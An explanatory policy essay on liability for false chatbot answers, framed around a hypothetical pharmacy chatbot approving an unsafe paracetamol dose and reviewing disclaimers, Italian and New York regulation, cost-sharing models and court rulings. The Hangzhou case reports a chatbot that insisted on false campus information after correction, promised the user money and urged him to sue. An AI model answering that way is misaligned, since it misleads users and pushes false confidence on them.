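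"AI can make mistakes" tells most users nothing new. Kelley and colleagues asked people to highlight the parts of sample notices that they found helpful or unhelpful. Helpful marks outnumbered unhelpful ones by four to one for "Verify the results", compared with 1.5 to one for "AI can make mistakes". Several people wanted to know how to check the results, and one complained that checking "seems to defeat the purpose of AI". The researchers, who work for Google and the Ad Council's research institute, advise companies to give clear instructions for checking instead of repeating vague warnings. That seems sensible, although people who find an instruction helpful may not follow it.

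People also overstate how much they check. In the 2023 experiment with medical questions, participants said they had used the AI tool's linked sources for roughly two thirds of the answers, but they had clicked a link for only about one third. Some may have counted reading the links' titles as using the sources.

Even users who truthfully say they check answers can miss important errors. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The answer about four tablets didn't look suspicious, because it included the correct daily maximum and its arithmetic was right.

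The daughter needed to read something like "never take more than two 500 mg tablets at once". This is the dosing instruction from the packet, not a warning about AI, and the chain could display it beside every answer that mentions paracetamol, whatever the model had written.

### Italy's cases against three chatbot companies

Regulators and legislators have mostly chosen the standing notice, which is easy to add and inspect. On 30 April the Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed three investigations into chatbot providers: DeepSeek from China, Mistral from France, and Scaleup, which runs the Nova AI app. The authority had used its powers over unfair commercial practices to investigate whether the companies told consumers clearly enough about hallucinations, both in the chatbot interface and before people signed up or paid.

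The authority fined none of the companies. Under Italy's Consumer Code, it can accept a company's promises and close a case without finding that the company broke the law, and it did this in all three cases. The cases therefore don't establish that a chatbot without a warning is illegal in Italy, though other chatbot companies can see from them what the authority expects.

The companies agreed to put permanent notices in Italian below their chat windows, with links to information about hallucinations. They also agreed to tell people, before they register or buy, that the output may be unreliable and that they should verify it. People in the survey by Kelley and colleagues preferred that sort of wording, but the notices are the same for every question, and the experiments suggest that they will have small effects at best. DeepSeek also promised to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations,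 while acknowledging that current technology can't prevent them entirely. This was the only commitment in the authority's announcement that might make the answers more accurate.

Nova AI, which lets people use several chatbots in one place, is the most relevant example for application builders. It agreed to make clear that it doesn't combine or process the chatbots' responses, and to describe each chatbot in more detail. The authority wanted these warnings to come from the business whose app the consumer had opened, rather than leaving them to the companies behind the chatbots.

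A pharmacy chain would be in much the same position, with less excuse. It couldn't truthfully promise to leave the responses alone, because it writes the chatbot's instructions and supplies its documents. From Nova AI's commitment, users also learn whose model they are talking to, which a pharmacy's customers rarely know. Knowing this won't help them spot a wrong dose, but it could help them complain to the right company.

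### New York's vetoed bill

New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required an accuracy notice on every generative AI system. In 2024, Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers. Two of them, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, introduced the bill, numbered A3411B in its final Assembly version. According to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, it would have required the "owner, operator or licensee" of a system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" on its user interface that the output "may be inaccurate".

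The bill's wording covered both the pharmacy, which operates the chatbot and perhaps licenses the model, and the provider, which owns the model but doesn't control the pharmacy's website. It didn't rank their responsibility. A provider would probably have protected itself by requiring builders to display the notice, as Anthropic's terms already require its customers to warn their users about factual statements.

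The New York State Senate's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), set a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation and counted each user who didn't get the notice as a separate violation. A pharmacy chain that failed to show the notice to 200,000 users could in theory have owed $200 million. It could have avoided the penalty by adding one sentence to its website, even if its chatbot kept approving dangerous doses, because the bill didn't require companies to make answers more accurate.

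The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously. Campbell reports that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies lobbied against it, warning that it might be unconstitutional. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor over it. The bill would have changed little for some companies. ChatGPT, for example, already shows such a notice. Grok, the chatbot on X, has one in its terms but not on the screen where people type their questions.

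Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. She wrote that it took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" by requiring notices on all generative AI systems regardless of context. It would have covered artistic and expressive work not meant to be factual, which she thought might violate federal free speech protections.

Her point about scope is a good argument for a narrower bill. The Senate version's definition of generative AI included systems that make images, video and audio, so even a tool for drawing dragons would have had to warn users that its output may be inaccurate. The argument doesn't apply to a pharmacy chatbot, because customers expect every answer it gives to be true. A narrower bill would still have to deal with general chatbots, which write stories and answer medical questions in the same window.

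The bill was also a poor fit for the problem that prompted it. Vanel and Gonzalez, like the father, were affected third parties, and the notice would have gone to the people reading the allegations. It might have made some readers doubt the allegations, but in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people who saw a notice shared false answers about as often as people who didn't. A chatbot that declined to answer questions about crimes by named people would have protected the two lawmakers better.

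Vanel thought the wording was already flexible enough for different kinds of platform. He told Campbell he was willing to discuss the form of the notice but hoped she agreed that users should get some kind of disclosure. He also said he hopes to work out a compromise with the governor next year.

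## Arguments and incentives for placing the duty upstream or downstream

New York's vetoed bill would have put the same duty on a system's owner, operator and licensee. A shared duty works for a notice, since whoever controls the screen can add a line of text. It works less well for preventing wrong answers, because the model provider (upstream) and the application builder (downstream) can each do things the other can't. Most people who write about the problem want both companies to act, but they disagree about which should do more and which should pay when their efforts aren't enough.

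### The case for builders

*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a position paper from BSA, a trade group for business software companies, argues that responsibilities should "fit the role of the company". A developer can describe problems in its model's design and training, but generally doesn't know how other companies use the model. The company that uses it can judge whether the use is suitable, arrange human oversight, review outputs and hear complaints. BSA notes that privacy laws already give one set of duties to the business that decides how and why to use personal data, and another to the business that handles the data on its instructions.

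BSA's argument about knowledge is right, because only the pharmacy chain knew what its product pages contained and could have noticed that they left out the single-dose limit. Its comparison with privacy law is weaker. A business that handles data for someone else follows instructions, whereas a model provider makes its most important choices, such as how readily the model guesses, before the pharmacy chain becomes a customer. BSA also accepts that companies using AI typically lack direct insight into its training, so its principle gives duties to providers too. The principle doesn't settle who pays for the father's time in hospital.

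The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that collected views on AI accountability. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) records that the Center wanted regulators to focus on operators, the companies that put algorithms to use, rather than on developers, because operators' choices do most to determine how an algorithm affects people. This is arguably true in the pharmacy case, since the decision that mattered most was to let a chatbot discuss doses at all. But if 500 pharmacy chains did this with the same model, a regulator that looked only at operators would have to examine 500 chatbots to deal with one flaw.

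Another argument for placing the duty downstream is that providers can't foresee every use of their models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, think it unlikely that upstream developers could predict or address the risks of every change that other companies make to their models. They are surely right, but a provider can still foresee the common uses. Brown's report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a compromise that European policymakers have debated, based on the rules for medicines and chemicals. Producers usually aren't liable for misuse, but regulators increasingly expect them to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider could reasonably say it didn't foresee a zoo using its model to work out doses for elephants, but not a pharmacy using it to work out doses of paracetamol, especially if the provider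 had promoted the model for health questions.

Even critics of regulating providers accept that providers should share information with downstream companies. Project DISCO, a technology industry policy site, argued that outside auditors would struggle as much as developers to detect critical harms in advance, but said developers should share enough information for downstream companies to meet their own obligations.

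The last argument for placing the duty on builders is that they chose to use AI and profit from it. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so it should be liable for its AI's mistakes too. Otherwise it would have an incentive to replace its writers, lawyers or doctors with AI, which would both cost less and free it from liability.

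This is a convincing reason not to leave the loss with the daughter or her father. It is less useful for deciding how the pharmacy chain and the provider should divide it, because Schneier and Sanders' main example is Google's AI search summaries, where one company both supplies the AI and publishes the answers. They also accept that liability might make AI doctors and lawyers unprofitable, which could hurt people who have no other source of advice. But customers with dose questions can read a leaflet, ask a pharmacist or use a simple web form, so they wouldn't lose much if a pharmacy stopped its chatbot from answering them.

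### The case for providers

The pharmacy chain can block a bad answer, but it can't stop the model from producing one. Several commenters told NTIA that developers should be accountable because they make critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of their systems. A provider can also correct an error once for everybody. Suppose it would cost a provider $200,000 to train its model not to confuse single-dose and daily limits, while 500 pharmacy chains would each spend $5,000 on a filter. The filters would cost $2.5 million in total and wouldn't protect people who asked the same question in a fitness app.

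A group of European civil society organisations made this argument in an open letter in October 2022, which Brown quotes. They pointed out that one general-purpose system can underlie several hundred products, all of which inherit its failures. They wrote that moving all the legal obligations to downstream companies "would make these systems less safe", since those companies probably lack the skills and access to change the model. But they also thought these companies were best placed to arrange human oversight and do additional accuracy testing. Their objection to builders carrying the whole duty is therefore compatible with most of what BSA wants.

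Correcting a model upstream changes it for every customer, but not all customers want the same correction. In the dosing study by Kousar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra approved only about half of the doses that the labels permit. Making it more cautious might suit a pharmacy but frustrate a nurse who already knows the limits. No customer benefits from a model that confuses two limits, however, so the argument for upstream correction is much stronger for plain mistakes than for the model's level of caution.

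The size of the biggest providers is another reason to make them responsible. Schneier and Sanders calculate that if Google's summaries are wrong 10% of the time, its five trillion searches a year produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but even a hundredth of it would be 160 a second, far more than any pharmacy could produce.

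Providers are also richer than application builders, and there are fewer of them. Williams and colleagues say it is sensible to start with upstream developers because they generally have the resources to reduce risks. Downstream companies are numerous and varied. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Williams and colleagues are mainly concerned with grave dangers such as bioterrorism, but the number of companies matters for regulating false output too, because a regulator can inspect a dozen providers more thoroughly than 18,000 builders.

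Providers' wealth is a stronger argument for making them pay for the harm misinformation causes than for making them do all the work of preventing it. If the law always made the richest company in the chain pay, a pharmacy that builds an application on the provider's model would have less reason to check its own product pages.

### Is a model a raw material or a component?

Product liability law has long dealt with suppliers, so people look to it for comparisons. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* reports that participants at a roundtable in Singapore asked whether a model is more like a raw material or a manufactured component. The provider might be liable only for the model's general soundness if it is like a raw material, but has greater liability if it is like a component, with significant design choices and flaws that only its maker knows about. Someone also compared developers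 to universities, which aren't responsible for what their graduates do.

The component comparison fits better than the university one, because an injured patient can sue a graduate but can't sue a model. The provider also decided how to train the model and how readily it should guess, and the pharmacy chain can't inspect either decision. Norhashim notes that access to this information, as with open-source models, might reduce a developer's liability. But a pharmacy could download every parameter of an open-weight model and still not know that it confuses two limits.

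Brown cites *MacPherson v Buick*, an American case from 1916, to support giving the duty to the company best able to control the risk. New York's highest court held that Buick should have tested a car's component parts before selling it, since neither the buyer nor the local dealer could do so. The case is often useful to people who want to regulate big manufacturers, but it also supports placing the duty on application builders, because Buick had bought the defective wheel from another company, much as a builder gets its model from a provider. A pharmacy might reply that language models are harder to inspect than wheels. However, the court asked only for "ordinary and simple tests", and asking a chatbot a few hundred questions about doses is fairly simple.

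### The least-cost avoider

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes an economic principle from Steven Shavell's 1987 work on accident law. The principle is that when two parties could each have prevented a loss, liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the one who can reduce the expected harm at the least cost. Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing 1,000 counts as 100.

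The principle works well when a problem has one obvious remedy. If a leaflet is missing from the pharmacy's website, the chain can add it in five minutes and the provider can't, so the chain should be liable. If the provider accidentally releases a faulty version of the model overnight, the provider should be liable.

Placing the duty on one party alone works badly when both ought to take care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that where several parties could each reduce the harm, any party the rule exempts will invest too little in preventing it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves the final step is exposed to liability, while whoever designed the faulty search or memory system is not. A pharmacist who approved a chatbot's answers would be in much the same position.

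*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises each organisation to take on the risk tasks for which it has enough information and ability to do something useful, or substantially more than others in the chain. This includes organisations that could develop the ability, so a pharmacy that has never learned to test a chatbot could still be responsible for testing one. The advice doesn't assign responsibility to a single party, so two companies may end up with the same task. The arithmetic below shows why this can be cheaper than relying on one of them. The advice is voluntary, though, so a company that would save money by ignoring it needs some other reason to follow it.

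### When both should take care

Suppose deploying a chatbot risks a loss of 1,000, in any currency. The provider can take precautions costing 12, such as retraining the model on dose limits, and the builder can take precautions costing 18, such as testing and filtering the answers.

| Who takes care | Probability of the loss | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
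| **Provider only** | 6% | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| **Builder only** | 5% | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| **Both** | 2% | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The best result is for both the provider and the builder to take care, but making either one liable for everything gives the other no reason to act. If the builder is liable, it takes care because spending 18 cuts its expected loss by 50. The provider does nothing, and the total cost is 68. If the provider is liable, only the provider takes care, and the total cost is 72. The builder is therefore the least-cost avoider, meaning the company that should act if only one can. Its care costs more than the provider's, but it prevents enough additional harm to make up the difference.

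If the provider and the builder split the loss equally, both take care. When the builder is already taking care, the provider's care reduces the expected loss from 50 to 20. The provider's half of that saving is 15, more than the 12 it spends on care. When the provider is already taking care, the builder's care reduces the expected loss from 60 to 20. The builder's half of that saving is 20, more than the 18 it spends. The total cost, including care and the remaining expected loss, falls to 50.

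An equal split doesn't always give both parties enough reason to act, however. If the cost of the builder's care rose to 25, perhaps because a pharmacist had to review some answers, the total cost would still be lowest, at 57, with both acting. But the builder would be spending 25 to save itself 20, so it would stop, and the total would rise to 72.

No other split of the loss would lead both companies to act. The builder will act alongside the provider only if it bears at least 62.5% of the loss, and the provider will act alongside the builder only if it bears at least 40%, which adds up to more than 100%. More generally, dividing a single loss may not give both companies enough reason to act, because each pays the full cost of its own care but gets only part of the benefit.

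A negligence rule could do better by making a company that skips reasonable care pay the whole loss if the other company was careful. The builder would then expect to pay 60 if it skipped care that costs 25, and the provider would expect to pay 50 if it skipped care that costs 12, so both would take care. But a court would have to know what reasonable care was and whether each company had taken it, which is difficult without good logs. The remaining expected loss of 20 would also fall on people like the father, since neither company would have been careless. Brown mentions a similar idea in the Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy. It would have set a standard of care for software makers, protected those that took reasonable measures, and stopped makers from disclaiming liability by contract.

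### Losses that neither company pays

So far the provider and the builder have paid for the whole loss between them, but in practice they may not. At the original costs, the builder takes care only if it bears at least 45% of the loss, so under an equal split the two companies must together bear at least 90%. If users and victims are left with more than 10%, the builder stops taking care and the total cost rises from 50 to 72.

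An experiment on how jurors assign fault suggests that this could happen. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, such as one about a weight-loss plan, and divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

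In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim's or user's share of the blame went up. Some of that is unavoidable, since three parties now had to divide the blame that four had shared. When the researchers allowed for this, the figure was 27%. The result is still worrying for the father, because a jury that starts by blaming the chatbot might end up blaming his daughter for trusting it. But the experiment treated the developer and deployer as one company, so it doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between a provider and a pharmacy.

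Nguyen and colleagues propose "joint and several liability" for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under this rule, a victim can collect full compensation from any one of the parties at fault. If a court found a small software company 90% at fault and the model provider 10%, but the software company was bankrupt, the victim could recover the full amount from the provider. Nguyen and colleagues admit that the rule could be expensive for small AI companies.

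Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to take care. A software company with assets of 300 can't lose more than 300, however large the claim. If it alone is liable, taking care costs it 18 but saves it only 15, by halving a 10% chance of losing 300, so it takes no care. The provider isn't liable and takes none either, so the total cost is 100, the same as with no liability. Compulsory insurance could help, although Norhashim notes that insurance works best when insurers have adequate information about the risks, and that it may make the insured less careful.

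### When a contract could repair the problem

In principle, the companies could agree on the cheapest arrangement whatever the liability rule. If they split the loss equally and the builder's care costs 25, the provider could pay the builder 10 to take care. The builder's total cost would then fall from 30 to 25 and the provider's from 42 to 32. If the builder instead bears all the liability and its care costs 18, it could pay the provider 15 to retrain the model. The provider would make a profit of 3, and the builder's total cost would fall from 68 to 53.

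This works only if each company can check that the other kept its promises. A promise to "take reasonable care" is hard to check, but either company could test a promise that the model will approve no more than 2% of prohibited doses in an agreed set of 230 questions.

Builders also have to be able to negotiate with developers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers and deployers can usually settle liability by contract because both are likely to be corporations. Their example is Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 and has the bargaining power to protect itself. Norhashim reports that banks, which are directly liable for failures in their AI systems, have been negotiating specific terms with developers. This supports making builders liable, since a powerful builder can pass the pressure on to the developer, but a pharmacy chain on standard terms can't do the same.

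Even a provider willing to negotiate might not find anyone to pay for the improvement. If it has 500 customers like the pharmacy chain, and retraining costs 12 per customer, the total cost is 6,000 and the total saving would be 15,000. But each chain would save only 30, so none will pay for the retraining alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. A trade association could perhaps organise them, or the provider could retrain the model and raise everyone's price slightly.

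Finally, the provider and deployer have little reason to bargain over preventing harm unless at least one of them expects to pay for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a contract between them doesn't allocate anything to the person harmed. If the father never learns that his daughter got the advice from a chatbot, he won't sue. When both companies expect most victims not to sue, they save little by preventing harm.

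### How a rule for builders can make products less safe

In the worked example, a provider with no liability does nothing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes another possibility, that a safety rule for builders could make a provider do less than it would have done with no rule.

Their mathematical model has a regulator, a "generalist" that makes a general-purpose AI model (the provider), and a "domain specialist" that adapts it for a particular use (the builder). The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one company, both or neither. The companies then bargain over how to split the revenue. Next, the provider chooses how safe to make its model, and finally the builder chooses how much safety to add. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

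In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The provider brings it from zero up to *b*₀, and the builder raises it to *b*₁. Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue is *r* times *b*₁, and the provider's share of it is *d*. Costs rise with the square of each company's contribution, which means that every additional improvement is more expensive than the one before:

- provider's profit = *d* · *r* · *b*₁ − *c*₀ · *b*₀²
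- builder's profit = (1 − *d*) · *r* · *b*₁ − *c*₁ · (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

Here *c*₀ and *c*₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. Setting *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ to 1 and splitting the revenue equally gives these results:

| Minimum safety level | Provider's contribution | Builder's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
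| **0.49 for the builder** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| **0.60 for the builder** | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| **0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the builder** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, the builder adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done. If the provider contributed nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and revenue would halve, so the provider contributes the other 0.25. Now suppose a rule requires the builder to ensure a minimum of 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 the product reached without it. The builder must reach 0.49 by itself if necessary, so the provider can contribute nothing, save all its costs and still collect its share of nearly the same revenue. The builder moves last and can only accept a tiny profit or quit. It accepts, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

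Safety can fall further than that. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe, and one just above 0.375 reduces its safety by about a quarter. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies bargain over the revenue instead of splitting it equally, and the final level is again 0.49. They prove that, in the one-number version, some minimum below the unregulated level makes the product less safe whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums is wider when the provider's share is larger. They found the same effect when they added performance as a second quality and solved nearly 50,000 versions of the game by computer.

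A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way. At 0.60 the product becomes safer, although the builder does nearly all the safety work and makes no profit. Rules for both companies can do much better. In the last row, safety doubles and both profits rise by a third. The companies wouldn't reach this result by themselves, because once the provider had contributed 0.50, the builder would make more money by stopping at 0.75. A rule assures each company that the other will do its share, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for regulation.

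In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, July 2026), Laufer compares model providers to restaurant suppliers. If the law required restaurants to inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks.

The model depends on several assumptions that fit the pharmacy case poorly. One is that customers notice safety and pay for it. The daughter believed the wrong answer, so no company lost a sale over the error. If customers can't see a certain kind of error, companies may do very little about it without a rule, in which case even a weak rule for builders would be an improvement.

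Another assumption is that the builder can make up for anything the provider leaves out. A pharmacy that builds on a rented model can filter its answers but can't retrain it. If builders couldn't meet the minimum without the provider's help, the provider would have to keep contributing or lose its customers.

In the basic model, the provider also serves only one builder. A real provider sells to thousands of businesses and is unlikely to neglect the accuracy of its AI model just because pharmacies have to test their chatbots. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three builders in which a rule for all of them made the product less safe in two of the three fields. The danger of such neglect therefore seems greater with a rule for every builder than with one for pharmacies alone. Competition may reduce that danger, since providers that publish hallucination scores have a reason to improve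 them whatever rules their customers face.

Laufer and colleagues don't test the model against data from real companies. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. But it gives regulators a good reason to find out how well products already perform before setting a minimum. In the study by Kousar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra rejected about 85% of prohibited doses with no help from a builder. A rule that pharmacy chatbots must reject 80% would be the weak kind. A stricter rule, paired with a requirement that providers test their models on doses and publish the results, would make it harder for the provider to leave the work to the pharmacy.

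## Court rulings on whether a warning removes liability

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent false output only if the company can't avoid that liability with a warning. If "AI can make mistakes" defeated every claim, the pharmacy chain could put that line under its chat window and save the cost of testing doses. Courts in the United States, Canada, Germany and China have ruled on false answers from chatbots and AI search summaries, and they differ widely on how much a warning protects the company.

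One simple possible explanation is that a warning removes liability only toward people who read it, though one of the best-known rulings does not fit this well. If the daughter saw a notice and used the answer anyway, she arguably accepted the risk of a mistake, but her father did not, because he never saw the screen. This rule seems fair and would protect affected third parties better than users.

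### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation over a summary ChatGPT generated for a journalist, Frederick Riehl. Riehl had asked for a summary of a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money.

Riehl had more warning than almost any reader would. He knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had seen several notices from OpenAI about it. He also knew that the version he was using had no data recent enough to cover the lawsuit, and he sat on the foundation's board. He worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

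On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court gave OpenAI summary judgment, which means that it decided the case without a trial after both sides had gathered evidence. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's separate grounds:

- The answer wasn't defamatory. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, knowing what he knew and having seen the warnings, would not have taken it as fact without trying to verify it.
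- OpenAI wasn't negligent. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He argued that releasing a model known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable however careful it had been.
- OpenAI didn't act with "actual malice". In the United States, a public figure has to show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to prevent errors and warn users as industry-leading, and Walters didn't rebut this.
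- Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that the answer had cost him nothing, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The warnings helped OpenAI because they affected how a reader would understand the answer and were evidence that OpenAI had taken care. But Walters would probably have lost without them, since he had no loss and no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He adds that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to prevent defamation liability, lawsuits of this kind are pointless.

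Most readers are less careful than Riehl, and Nahar and colleagues found that people often miss false answers even when shown a notice. The court's conclusion was about a reader in Riehl's position, so it may not extend to someone who reads the same notice and still believes the answer.

If readers' awareness of mistakes defeats a claim, it is also, oddly, legally safer to run a notoriously unreliable chatbot than a good one. A chatbot that answers 99 dose questions in 100 correctly gives its customers good reason to believe the wrong answer too, despite a warning in small print. So courts should arguably give warnings less weight as models improve.

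### The campus that didn't exist as described

In China, a company defeated a claim by a user who had been warned. In 2025 the user, a student, asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

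The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the dismissal to December 2025. Ivy Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* dates it to January 2026, but that must be wrong, because the lawyers cite a notice the court published on 29 December 2025 announcing that the judgment had already taken effect.

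The promise of money didn't bind the company. Under Chinese law an AI system can't make a legal commitment of its own, and the court found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to make one. The student also couldn't reasonably rely on the promise, because such systems are unpredictable.

The court asked whether the company was at fault for the false information. It treated the chatbot as a service, so it didn't apply strict product liability, under which a producer can be liable without fault. It also reasoned that nobody could expect the operator of a general chatbot to check every answer. But the company did have to tell users prominently about the chatbot's limits and use industry-standard technical safeguards. It had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the chat screen, and it showed that it had several layers of safeguards. The student also hadn't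 shown any actual harm.

The warning was therefore one part of reasonable care, not a complete defence. The same warning might have protected a pharmacy much less. For professional questions that affect someone's safety, the court expected a prominent warning at the appropriate moment, which sounds more like a notice that appears when a user asks about a dose than permanent small print. It also said that services in fields such as healthcare must meet higher technical standards. A pharmacy chatbot that displayed "AI can make mistakes" and approved taking four tablets at once could fail both requirements.

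Shimeng Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in October 2026, compares the Hangzhou case with three others. One of the three is also Chinese and is probably a case from Nanjing. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held a provider liable for false output that damaged a person's reputation. Like the Hangzhou court, the Nanjing court did not impose strict liability.

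The OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a similar dispute. Baidu's AI had falsely stated that a lawyer had been convicted of a crime and sentenced to prison, and a court ordered the company to apologise. This may be the Nanjing case. The OECD's summary is AI-generated.

Chinese courts don't put all the responsibility on providers. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* reports a ruling that people who publish AI-written text must check its accuracy. The defendant had tried to blame the AI. Under a similar rule, Riehl could have been liable to Walters if he had published ChatGPT's accusation.

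### Air Canada and a German clinic

Air Canada had to compensate a customer misled by its chatbot, unlike the company in Hangzhou, which didn't have to honour its chatbot's promise. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket straight away and claim the reduction within 90 days, but Air Canada didn't accept claims made after the journey.

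In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. This covers false statements that a business makes carelessly and a customer reasonably relies on. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and noted that its answer linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

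Air Canada didn't rely on a warning that the chatbot could be wrong, so the case doesn't settle how much such a warning would have helped. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since Moffatt consulted it weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Still, the airline was held liable even though the chatbot linked to the correct answer, which is more useful than a general warning.

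Differences in the facts help explain the two outcomes. Moffatt asked Air Canada about its own fares, which it ought to know, and lost money by believing the answer. The student asked a general chatbot about a campus its provider didn't run, didn't believe the answer and lost nothing. A pharmacy is closer to Air Canada, because its customers expect it to know about the medicines it sells.

The case of the German clinic Aesthetify is even closer to the pharmacy's. In April 2025 the chatbot on its website answered yes when asked whether the clinic's two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two more questions, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued under the law against misleading commercial practices, and the Higher Regional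 Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on 12 May 2026.

The clinic told the court that a contractor, Curia Consulting, had built and configured the chatbot. It said the contractor had used only the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, none of which contained the error. It also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen these answers.

The judges treated the answers as the clinic's own statements. In their view, a chatbot is a technical tool, and the clinic's repair of it showed that the clinic had enough control. After the association complained, the clinic switched the chatbot off, then had two safeguards added, an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and a filter that blocked the word. Any application builder can easily add such safeguards. The court thought patients would obviously ask about qualifications, so even under a more lenient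 test the clinic should have made sure before launch that the chatbot answered correctly. It added that healthcare businesses must meet especially strict standards.

The clinic argued that it didn't need a warning because people already know that AI makes mistakes and check its answers. The court replied that general experience does not support this claim, and that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust its answers.

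Most Americans in the survey by Kelley and colleagues knew that AI makes mistakes, so the court was partly wrong about what people know. It was mostly right about what they do, because hardly any of the regular users surveyed by Warren and colleagues always checked AI output.

Aesthetify must stop making the false claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It must also pay the association €260 for its warning letter. It had fixed the chatbot a year before the hearing, but had refused to pay the €260 or sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims. The ruling may not stand, as CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records that it wasn't final in June and that the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

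DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) cites the Canadian and German decisions together as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. If they do, a pharmacy chain would be judged no more leniently for an answer written by a chatbot. This approach is fairly predictable, since a pharmacy couldn't blame the printer if it put the wrong dose on a poster.

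### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

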